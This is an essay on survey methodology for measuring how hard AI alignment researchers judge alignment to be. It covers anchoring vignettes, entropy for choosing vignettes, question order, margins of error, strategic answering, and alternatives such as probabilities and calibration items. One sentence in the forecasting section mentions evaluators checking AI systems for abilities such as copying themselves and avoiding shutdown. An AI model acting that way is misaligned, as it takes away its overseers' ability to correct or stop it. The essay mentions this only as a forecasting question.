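The organisers of a survey should settle the main question before they write any vignettes, because vignettes can't repair a question that people read in different ways. The question has to specify which AI systems it covers, what counts as success and whether there is a deadline. Here is an invented draft:

*Think of AI systems that outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work. How hard is it to find a method that reliably gets such systems to do what their developers intend, even when people cannot check the results? Rate the amount of work still needed, starting from today's knowledge, and count work by AI as if people had done it. Ignore how harmful a failure would be. There is no deadline.*

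The opening sentence rules out present-day assistants, which even Hubinger considers mostly well aligned. A deadline would turn the question partly into a forecast of AI progress, because someone who expects such systems in two years would be rating a different task from someone who expects them in twenty. Counting AI's work as human work keeps the question in the same unit as the invented stories in the previous section, in which people solve a problem without AI assistance. But the draft therefore leaves out AI's help with the research, and Leike is optimistic largely because he expects AI to do much of it. The survey could ask separately what share of the remaining work respondents expect AI to do.

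The draft also drops the phrase "compared to other problems in AI", which the 2023 survey used. Respondents decide for themselves which problems to compare with, and may later choose different ones. *Response shifting*, a review of interview studies, describes cancer patients who explained their answers to the same questions at two different times. In 152 of 342 pairs of answers (44%), they compared themselves with a different group the second time.

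An eleven-point scale from 0 ("not hard at all") to 10 ("extremely hard") would suit this survey better than five categories, which force ties and leave very pessimistic respondents no room at the top. People who think no amount of work would be enough should have a separate box, and the organisers should report how many tick it.

### Two or three well-placed stories

King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes per question, and *Anchoring Vignettes* mentions surveys with as many as 12. Those surveys covered a large part of the world's population, and the guide suggests that a less diverse group may need far fewer. According to the guide, the placement of vignettes matters more than their number. A vignette helps most when it is close to the respondent's own answer, preferably with another vignette on the other side of that answer. In a question about mobility, a vignette about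 someone who can run 500 miles in a day would be useless because it is too far from any respondent's own answer.

King and Wand introduced a way to compare sets of vignettes, based on how evenly they spread respondents over the corrected positions. If P(j) is the share of respondents in position j, the entropy of the set is:

H = −[P(1) ln P(1) + P(2) ln P(2) + … + P(2J+1) ln P(2J+1)]

H is 0 if all respondents are in the same position, and its maximum is ln(2J+1), when every position has the same number of respondents. For respondents with a range of positions, the analyst uses the worst-case assignment described earlier, so ties and misorderings lower H.

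Wand and colleagues calculated this for four of the invented characters in their free expression survey. Besides Kay, Michael and Sonny, they included Bob, who writes to newspapers about politics but hides his real name. The table shows the best set of each size. Its third column converts H into the number of equally full positions that would give the same score.

| Best set | Entropy | Equally full positions | Respondents with a range |
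|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1.044 | 2.8 of 3 | 0 |
| Bob and Sonny | 1.489 | 4.4 of 5 | 425 |
| Kay, Bob and Sonny | 1.845 | 6.3 of 7 | 532 |
| All four | 1.902 | 6.7 of 9 | 1,013 |

The fourth character adds very little and nearly doubles the number of people whose position is uncertain. A badly chosen pair can score lower than one good vignette. Kay and Michael, who both criticise the government openly, score 0.920 together, less than Bob alone. Small differences in score shouldn't decide which vignettes to use, though. Kay and Sonny score 1.467, slightly less than Bob and Sonny, but leave fewer than half as many people with an uncertain position.

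For alignment, three stories seem a sensible number. The four stories drafted earlier leave large gaps. The twenty-five-year effort, for example, takes 188 times as much work as the four-year one. The organisers could drop the six-week story and add two that fill the gaps:

| Story | Researchers | Failed approaches | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 100 | 3 | 400 |
| Eleven years | 500 | 10 | 5,500 |
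| Twenty-five years | 3,000 | 30 | 75,000 |
| Forty years | 14,000 | 100 | 560,000 |
| Seventy years | 60,000 | 300 | 4.2 million |

They could then test all five stories and keep three. If most respondents rate alignment about as difficult as the twenty-five-year story, it would make sense to keep that story and its two neighbours.

The organisers should first remove vignettes that optimists and pessimists seem to read differently, then use entropy to choose among the rest. Entropy measures only how well a set of vignettes separates people. If pessimists saw far more difficulty in a vignette than optimists did, that difference might spread the answers more evenly and raise the entropy.

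### Should the stories come before the main question?

King and colleagues recommended asking the main question first, followed by the vignettes in random order. *Anchoring Vignettes* explains that people who read the vignettes first might answer the main question differently, and that the effect could depend on the vignettes' order. The guide also advises against sorting the vignettes from low to high, because some respondents would simply put one in each category.

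King later changed his mind about where to put the main question. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, report randomised experiments in a national telephone survey and an online survey. Respondents who rated the vignettes first defined the scale more similarly. Hopkins and King regard this as clearer communication of what the question means, not as bias. Putting the vignettes first would help a survey about alignment, because three vignettes describing different amounts of work would show respondents, before they rate alignment, that "hard" here means laborious rather than dangerous.

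Later evidence is less clear. Paccagnella and Guidolin (2023), in *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data*, mention that Hoffmann found no such benefit in a small sample of German students. In their own survey, 1,051 Italian bank customers rated how satisfied they were with their bank's website. They also rated two invented customers, one of whom has to phone a call centre to find a list of her expenses. Among the 513 people new to the survey, 41% of those who read about the invented customers first called themselves "very satisfied", compared with 35% of those who did not.

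In Paccagnella and Guidolin's model, this comes from a change in how satisfied people felt, with no significant change in their thresholds. Perhaps reading about Marine's troubles made them appreciate their own bank. Similarly, a researcher who has just read about 60,000 people working for 70 years might see alignment as more manageable. Paccagnella and Guidolin do not say which order is better.

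Since the evidence conflicts, the organisers should randomly assign half the respondents within each type of employer to see the vignettes before the main question, and the other half to see them after it. An order effect that is the same for optimists and pessimists then cancels out when the analyst compares them. If the organisers have to choose one order, the vignettes should go first unless the survey continues a series that began with the main question.

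Survey designers should have respondents rate alignment and the problem in each story separately, rather than asking whether alignment is harder than the problem in each story. Hopkins and King found that direct comparisons of this kind produced inconsistent and less informative answers.

### Pilot interviews and the order of the stories

Before the survey begins, the organisers should interview some people who think aloud while they answer it. About a dozen interviews would be a reasonable start, half with known optimists and half with known pessimists. Nobody who has discussed the vignettes at length should take part in the main survey. Because alignment is a small field, some interviewees could be doctoral students or people who have recently left the field, so that more current researchers remain eligible.

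The interviewer should listen for details that people add to the vignettes. A pessimist who says "it probably still fails when nobody is looking" has not accepted that the solution was complete, so the wording should be revised. Someone who says "a hundred people for four years isn't much" has understood the vignette and is only showing their thresholds.

Interviews can also reveal which instructions people ignore. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) describes health surveys that told respondents to imagine people of their own age. Older respondents seem to have imagined younger people and judged them by stricter standards, so the corrected ratings implausibly showed no decline in health with age. Making the age more prominent, in a short opening instruction or in every vignette, seemed to help. An alignment survey should therefore include "without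 AI assistance" in each vignette and put the instruction to ignore the harm from a failure next to the answer scale.

The most important check is whether optimists and pessimists put the vignettes in the same order. To tell the two groups apart without relying on their ratings of alignment difficulty, the organisers could use type of employer or a yes-or-no question at the end of the survey, such as whether refined versions of current methods will be enough.

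Suppose 60 optimists and 60 pessimists take the survey, and 27 of the 120 rate the twenty-five-year story as harder than the forty-year one. If 13 of the 27 are optimists and 14 are pessimists, random error is a plausible explanation. If 6 are optimists and 21 are pessimists, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. Pessimists may be reacting to something other than the amount of work, such as the number of failed approaches. Grol-Prokopczyk considers patterned misorderings like this especially worrying because they suggest that the vignettes vary along more than one dimension.

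Analysts often count ties as correct in this check, so someone who gives every story the same rating passes. The organisers should therefore report ties separately. They should also repeat the check in the full survey, because a dozen interviews are too few to compare percentages.

If pessimists see every vignette as harder by the same amount, they still rank the vignettes in the same order, so checking the order does not reveal the difference. Grol-Prokopczyk explains that researchers cannot observe people's thresholds or the levels they perceive, and generally have to assume one to estimate the other.

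A control story could help show whether the mention of AI affects ratings. A random half of respondents could read a version with the same number of people, years and failures, but about a problem in bridge design instead of AI. If pessimists rate the AI version as harder than optimists do, but both groups rate the bridge version alike, the mention of AI is probably affecting how difficult the story seems. If the groups differ equally on both versions, the cause could be either different rating thresholds or a general tendency to see problems as hard. This test would work better in a large survey of AI researchers than among 120 alignment specialists.

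### What 120 respondents can show

A survey of alignment researchers might get 100 to 150 replies, like the AE Studio survey. Suppose it gets 120, half from optimists and half from pessimists. Suppose also that within each group beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.6 points on the 0–10 scale, shifts in scale use have one of 0.8, and each rating contains random error of 0.9. These are the resulting 95% margins of error:

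| Quantity | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Raw gap between the groups | ±0.7 |
| Gap in their average ratings of three stories | ±0.3 |
| Corrected gap, if everyone rates all three stories | ±0.7 |
| Corrected gap, if only 15 people per group rate one story each | ±1.0 |

The survey would clearly show a real gap of 2 points but could easily miss one of 0.5. It could just about detect a threshold difference of 0.4 to 0.6, the size suggested by the earlier figures from online workers and American voters. Correction doesn't reduce precision here if everyone rates every story, because each person's rating habits affect how they rate both alignment and the stories, and largely cancel out.

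Saving experts' time is a poor reason to show the vignettes to only some of them. Three short vignettes might take each person two minutes, or about four hours in total for 120 people, while a dozen 45-minute pilot interviews would take nine hours. The greater danger is that busy people will abandon a long survey, so the organisers should cut other questions before cutting vignettes.

| Respondents | Who rates the stories | Analysis |
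|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 50 | Everyone rates all three | Show the individual answers, without a statistical model |
| About 100 to 150 | Everyone rates all three | Subtract each person's average story rating from their rating of alignment, then compare groups; use the recode as a check |
| Several hundred or more | Everyone, or a random subset | CHOPIT, with a few traits that might predict thresholds |

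The cut-offs are rules of thumb. Subtraction removes shift but not stretch, so the analyst should also compare how far apart each group rates the easiest and hardest stories. If the distances differ, the two-vignette formula can correct for the stretch. The formula is safer to apply to group averages, where random errors mostly cancel, than to individuals. The recode is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the eleven points being evenly spaced.

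The organisers should publish the raw and corrected results side by side, along with each group's ratings of the vignettes. If the raw gap between two groups is 1.9 points and the corrected gap is 1.6, readers can be fairly confident that the groups differ, whichever figure they trust more. If the corrected gap is only 0.2, the correction may have removed a difference in how the groups use the scale or, because of leakage, real disagreement. Readers who saw only the corrected figure would not know that the correction had shrunk the gap.

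### Respondents who want to influence the result

Policymakers and journalists may read the results, which gives some researchers a reason to exaggerate. If 10 of 60 pessimists rate alignment 2 points harder than they believe it is, their group's average rises by 0.33. The correction doesn't remove this increase if those 10 rate the vignettes honestly.

The correction also gives respondents a new way to cheat, which is to misrate the stories. Suppose a respondent's honest ratings are 3 for the easier story, 7 for the harder one and 6 for alignment. These place alignment three quarters of the way from the easier story to the harder one. If the respondent instead rates the stories 2 and 6, alignment appears as hard as the harder story, even though the alignment rating is still 6.

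Anonymity helps people who fear for their reputation or job, but it does not stop anyone from trying to influence the published average. The organisers can make manipulation harder by writing the analysis plan in advance and keeping it sealed until the survey closes. This prevents respondents from tuning their answers to the formula and organisers from picking a formula that gives the result they like. Shuffling the vignettes for two questions together, as King and colleagues often do, could also make the vignettes' purpose less obvious, but it would make the survey longer.

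The organisers could test for exaggeration by reminding a random half of respondents, just before the main question, that policymakers may read the results. If the reminder raises pessimists' ratings of alignment but not of the stories, some pessimists are probably answering strategically. But with 30 pessimists in each half, the margin of error would be about 1 point, so the test would miss small effects. The reminder might also encourage exaggeration, which is a good reason to run the test in a separate study.

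### When the average falls between two surveys

Suppose the organisers run the survey in 2027 and again in 2029, and the average rating of alignment falls from 7.4 to 6.6. Researchers may have come to believe that alignment is easier, or they may now require more difficulty before giving a high rating. With these invented numbers, the stories show which it was:

| Average rating | 2027 | 2029, if beliefs moved | 2029, if thresholds moved |
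|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Eleven-year story | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Twenty-five-year story | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Forty-year story | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

This works only if respondents still see the same difficulty in the vignettes. If rapid AI progress made both alignment and 25 years of human research seem easier, all the ratings could fall by 0.8. The data would match the table's last column exactly, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that beliefs about alignment had not changed.

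People sometimes change their rating of the same vignette. Angelini, Cavapozzi and Paccagnella (2009), in *Dynamics of Work Disability Reporting in Europe*, studied 796 people in six countries who rated three invented workers in 2004 and again in 2006. 42% changed their rating of Kevin, who has mild back pain, 39% of Anthony, who has short spells of depression, and 28% of Eve, who has had heart problems. Angelini and colleagues conclude that shifting thresholds explain much of the change in people's reports of their own ability to work.

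Those percentages overstate the drift, because random error alone would lead some people to tick a different category the second time. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the same study, 7.5% of people moved into the group that reported a work disability and 7.8% moved out, so the overall rate hardly changed. Drift also varies between studies, and *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* reports only small changes in patients' vignette ratings over time.

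A change in who answers a survey can look like a change in beliefs. Suppose optimists rate alignment 5.4 on average and pessimists rate it 9.4. With 60 of each in 2027, the overall average is 7.4. If 84 optimists and 36 pessimists reply in 2029, it falls to 6.6 although nobody has changed their mind. If both groups use the scale the same way, the vignette ratings stay the same, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that beliefs had changed. The mix of respondents could easily shift as new people join the field, or if discouraged researchers stop answering surveys.

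Asking the same people again solves this problem for those who reply both times, and it makes the estimate of the change more precise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7, the margin of error is about ±0.3 with the same 120 people, compared with ±0.5 with 120 different people each time. The organisers can link the answers without collecting names by having each respondent create a code that the respondent can work out again later.

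A survey that asks the same researchers again still needs vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* notes that re-asking people without vignettes can show the effects of things that change over time, but not anyone's actual level or the effect of a fixed trait. Re-asking alone also can't show whether their thresholds have moved.

Taking part once may affect later answers. In the Italian bank survey, 47% of people who had rated Marine four months earlier thought she was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, compared with 37% of newcomers. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the organisers of an alignment survey should still invite both newcomers and everyone who answered in 2027 to take part in 2029. They can then compare how newcomers and returning respondents rate the stories, and report the change among returning respondents separately from the change in the overall average.

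In a survey of this size, they could also interview people whose story ratings changed a great deal, to find out whether the story seemed easier or their idea of "hard" had changed. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 100 patients twice to explore whether vignettes could detect such changes in ratings of quality of life (*Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*).

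## When would a different question do better than vignettes?

A survey with vignettes leaves its answer categories vague and corrects afterwards for differences in how respondents use them. Organisers could instead try to prevent those differences by defining the categories or asking for a probability. They could also have respondents compare alignment directly with other problems, or measure people's rating habits with questions unrelated to AI.

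### Categories with written definitions

V-Dem defines its categories, but its experts still apply them differently. Its question about political killings describes five levels by how often killings happen and what the country's leaders do about them. At the second-lowest level, killings are frequent and top leaders are not actively working to prevent them. At the middle level, killings are occasional and leaders typically do not approve them. Pemstein and colleagues point out that experts can be more or less strict about such descriptions. Experts can disagree even about "non-existent", because two experts who know of no killings may still differ on whether the authorities fully respect people's freedom from political killings.

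Some cases also fit none of the definitions. A government might kill a few opponents on its leaders' direct orders. It kills too rarely for the lower categories, but its leaders are too involved for the upper ones. Experts then have to decide whether the frequency of killings or the leaders' involvement matters more.

An alignment survey could use Martin's ten levels as its answer categories, since each level is a possible answer to the main question. A respondent who ticks level 4 believes that AI-assisted supervision will be enough, which is much more informative than "harder". However, everyone has to read ten descriptions, and two people who tick level 4 may still disagree about whether getting that supervision to work will take two years or twenty.

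Respondents don't always use the definitions they are given. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this for decades. In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%, but members of its board gave him figures from 20% to 80% (Collins, *Words of estimative probability*). In an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, more than 5,000 people put numbers on 19 such phrases, and their answers also differed widely.

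American intelligence agencies now have official numerical ranges for such phrases. But people often ignore them, as *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes before reporting an experiment with 924 people on how best to present them. Readers can also misunderstand a range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for anything above 66% and "very likely" for anything above 90%, so 95% counts as both, though a reader could reasonably assume that "likely" stops at 90%. An alignment survey should print each definition next to its answer box and make sure that no two definitions overlap.

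### Probabilities of a defined event

If a survey asks for a number instead of a rating, respondents don't have to decide where "harder" begins. Here is an invented example: *If AI systems that outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work exist by 2040, what is the probability that by then one of them will have killed at least 1,000 people while pursuing aims its developers did not intend?*

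The first clause matters because, without it, the answer would also depend on how soon a respondent expects such systems. Two people with very different views of alignment could then give the same number, as in this invented example:

| Respondent | Such systems exist by 2040 | They kill 1,000 people, if they exist | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 18% |

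Even the conditional probability depends on more than difficulty. Someone may think alignment is fairly easy but expect a careless company to skip the work.

Numerical answers also depend on how the survey asks for them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked for some forecasts as a year, such as the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others as a probability, such as the chance that the event would happen within 25 years. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers in both formats, but the surveyed researchers' answers differed between formats for every event, and the analysts averaged the two sets of answers.

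In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covered every way this could happen, another covered only cases caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and a third covered only the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% for the broadest version and 10% for one of the narrower ones, although a narrower event cannot be more likely. If most people choose round numbers, a small difference between groups could move the median from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts also admits it is unclear which outcomes respondents have in mind, since "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes a lot besides extinction.

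### Does "5%" mean 5%?

People may also misreport very small probabilities. In a survey of college graduates, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, researchers showed some example probabilities to people from the same sample, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Critics of AI Impacts' survey therefore worry that an AI researcher who types "5%" may mean a far smaller probability.

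AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and it would be strange if answers of 10% and 50% also stood for tiny numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered the broadest version. With a median of 5%, the average could be that high only if a good number of answers were high. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one study that found the effect. If people really believed the tiny numbers, those who had thought hard about advanced AI should give lower answers, but their answers are similar or somewhat higher.

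These arguments make it unlikely that respondents who give the typical answer of 5% actually believe the chance is one in a million, but they do not show that respondents have a stable number in mind. The graduates cannot have believed both of their answers, and perhaps they believed neither. AI researchers probably handle probabilities better, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

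When people's stated probabilities differ from what they mean, differences in percentage points are much safer to report than ratios. Suppose pessimists say 50% and optimists say 5%, but the optimists really mean one in a million. The difference between the groups grows only from 45 to about 50 percentage points, but the ratio grows from 10 to 500,000.

### Would sharper questions make vignettes unnecessary?

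A critic could say that the survey created the problem vignettes address, and that if "harder" is vague, the organisers should ask about something else. The stories about finished efforts are open to this objection because they define difficulty as an amount of work. A survey could instead ask how many more person-years alignment will take. That question is quicker to answer than three stories and a rating, and it requires no assumption about thresholds.

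Later events can also prove a forecast right or wrong, which they can't do for a rating such as "much harder." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. The first group came closer, because OpenAI solved the problem about fluid motion in September 2026, as the blog Computational Complexity reported.

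The critic is largely right about surveys meant to measure only the amount of work. Such a survey should ask for person-years, at least alongside the rating. Some respondents will never have thought in those units, and respondents may disagree about whether an engineer who runs routine safety tests counts. Vignettes leave room for the same disagreement, because a respondent who reads about 3,000 researchers also has to decide what kind of work to imagine.

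The better reply is that a sharp question can be narrower than the disagreement it is meant to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts, while most of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. By the end, their median forecasts were:

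| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups seem to have almost nothing in common if you look only at the first row, and nearly to agree if you look only at the second. Part of this contrast arises because the organisers chose participants who disagreed about catastrophe by 2100, which was bound to make the gap especially large on that question. Still, although both questions describe fairly definite events, neither alone captures what the two groups disagree about.

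Answers also depend on exactly which outcomes a question covers. One reader of the project's results agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely. If that reader gave extremely bad outcomes a 20% chance, they would answer 4% to a question about extinction alone and look much more like a sceptic.

Questions that events will settle soon can miss even more of the disagreement. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. *Subjective-probability forecasts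 of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate.

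This evidence is a reason not to rely on any single sharp question, but it does not show that a rating with vignettes is better. Several sharp questions together can show exactly where people disagree. In the 2023 project, both groups gave powerful AI a chance of about 90% by 2100, but the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this only by 2450. No rating of alignment difficulty, however well corrected, could have revealed that. But the project took the typical concerned participant 31 hours and the typical sceptic 80.

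### Rankings against named problems

A survey can keep the broad idea of difficulty and still avoid thresholds by asking whether alignment is harder than, say, the Apollo programme. The respondent compares two perceived difficulties and needs no answer categories:

"harder than Apollo" if dᵢ > aᵢ

Here dᵢ is how hard respondent i thinks alignment is, and aᵢ is how hard they think Apollo was. Two respondents with the same beliefs will give the same answer, even if one uses strong words more freely than the other.

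The answers only rank alignment among the named problems. If two people both place alignment between Apollo and P versus NP, one may think it slightly harder than Apollo and the other nearly as hard as P versus NP. With five named problems, respondents can put alignment in only six places. If 70% of pessimists and 40% of optimists said alignment is harder than Apollo, an analyst still couldn't tell how far apart the groups' beliefs are.

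Comparing alignment with five other problems takes five questions. Comparing every pair among the six takes ten more, but lets the analyst spot contradictions, such as a respondent who says alignment is harder than Apollo, Apollo is harder than P versus NP, and P versus NP is harder than alignment. Hopkins and King found that direct comparisons produced inconsistent answers in their experiments, so a survey that relies on them should include at least some of these extra pairs.

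Rankings also share the main weakness of vignettes. If pessimists think Apollo was harder than optimists do, aᵢ rises along with dᵢ, and the ranking hides part of their disagreement. Another drawback of using famous problems is that AI may suddenly solve them. Rankings are therefore best as a quick check, or for a survey with room for only one or two extra questions.

### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues measured scale use with calibration questions, which ask people to rate something whose true level is the same for everyone. Vignettes are one kind, but calibration questions need not relate to the survey's topic. Respondents to the well-being survey rated the darkness of a circle, the curviness of some lines, and the size of a region on a map of an invented continent. They also rated vignettes about memory, access to information, and neighbourhood crime.

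The items came in sets of three, with low, medium and high levels. Respondents rated them on the same slider they used for their own well-being, from "Lowest level possible" to "Highest level possible". The researchers avoided pictures with an obvious unit, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded, and pictures that might seem good or bad. A random half of respondents rated the items before answering the well-being questions, and the rest did so afterwards.

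The analyst first averages everyone's ratings of each item, then fits a straight line that predicts one person's ratings from those averages. Suppose three items have averages of 30, 50 and 70, and respondents G and H also rate alignment (all these numbers are invented):

| Respondent | Ratings of the items | Fitted line | Rating of alignment | On the average person's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
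| G | 20, 50, 80 | 1.5 × average − 25 | 80 | 70 |
| H | 50, 60, 70 | 0.5 × average + 35 | 75 | 80 |

G gives alignment a higher difficulty rating than H does, but G also spreads ratings out much more. On the average person's scale, H thinks alignment is harder than G does.

Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individuals in this way, because the last column requires dividing by the slope of each person's line, which is hard to estimate precisely. Even with 18 items, the slopes had a typical standard error of 0.27, so H's true slope could easily be 0.25 or 0.75. For groups, they avoid the division. They use each person's line to predict how that person would rate something at the average level of the main question, then subtract the prediction from the actual rating. If that level is 70, the predictions are 80 for G and 70 for H, which leaves differences of 0 for G and 5 for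 H. The analyst then averages these differences within each group and compares the averages.

To test the method, Benjamin and colleagues had people rate their own height on the slider and also give it in feet and inches. Agreement between the two, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after correction. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Some of the improvement comes from removing random error rather than correcting scale use, but it is encouraging that items unrelated to height or weight helped. Height is an easier case than alignment, however, because few people have theories about height that they want to defend.

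### Do neutral items escape the influence of theory?

A belief about alignment should not affect how dark a circle looks. Respondents may have different screens or eyesight, but optimists and pessimists are unlikely to differ on average in either. Pictures therefore avoid the risk that respondents' beliefs about alignment change how they interpret a vignette.

The well-being survey suggests how much this could matter. People who rated the pictures higher also tended to rate their own lives slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.12, while the correlation for the vignettes was 0.39. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people may rate their own lives and the vignettes with more similar habits, since both are about well-being, or may fill in missing details of a vignette from their own lives. The survey had told them to imagine that everything else in their lives was unchanged, but the correlations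 were nearly identical in a follow-up survey about other people's lives that left out this instruction. People apparently fill in such details even when not asked to, and AI researchers would probably do the same when reading about an AI system.

Pictures weaken the case for response consistency, because the analyst has to assume that people use the scale for alignment as they use it for circles and lines. In the well-being survey, general habits explained only about three fifths of the differences in scale use, so neutral items would leave the rest uncorrected.

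A rough calculation shows when neutral items do better than vignettes. Suppose the true gap between pessimists and optimists is 2 points out of 10, and differences in scale use distort it by 0.5. If three fifths of the distortion comes from general habits, neutral items remove 0.3 and leave an error of 0.2. Vignettes with a leakage of L leave an error of 2L, so they do better only if L is below 0.1. The stories about finished efforts might have leakage that low, but descriptions of AI systems probably would not.

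Neutral items can also make a comparison worse. Suppose pessimists generally give ratings 0.3 points higher than optimists do, but lower their alignment ratings by 0.3 to avoid sounding alarmist. The raw gap in alignment ratings is then correct, and subtracting the 0.3-point difference found with the neutral items makes it 0.3 too small.

Items about difficulty outside AI, such as the bridge-design version of a vignette, are a compromise. Respondents would use "hard" in the same sense as in the main question, but their theories of alignment would affect their ratings less. If the corrected gap is similar with AI stories, bridge stories and pictures, the choice of method matters little. Otherwise, the organisers should publish all three results.

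Neutral items are especially useful in repeated surveys. AI progress between 2027 and 2029 may change how hard 25 years of human research seems, but it won't change how dark a circle looks. The organisers would have to repeat the items in each survey, because how people use the scale changes over time. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, about 89% of the variation in stretch persisted after a median of seven weeks, but only about 55% of the variation in shift did.

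The practical obstacle is the survey space that extra questions take up. Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, praises the work of Benjamin and colleagues but notes that it relies on many calibration questions and that it is unclear how well two or three would work. He also suspects that the burden of extra questions is a main reason few large surveys have adopted anchoring vignettes in 20 years. Busy AI researchers may be even less patient with calibration questions about circles, so the survey should explain what they are for.

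### Matching the method to the purpose

The best choice depends on what the organisers want to learn:

| Purpose | Method | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare optimists with pessimists | Ratings with stories about finished efforts, plus a question about person-years | Keeps the broad question and corrects for scale use | Leakage may hide real disagreement |
| Track change over time | The same numerical question each time, with neutral items beside any ratings | Numbers have no thresholds that can move, and pictures do not change with AI progress | Respondents may come to understand the question differently |
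| Inform a decision | The probability of the outcome that matters, with and without the proposed action | Shows what respondents think the action would achieve | The event may leave out outcomes that people care about |
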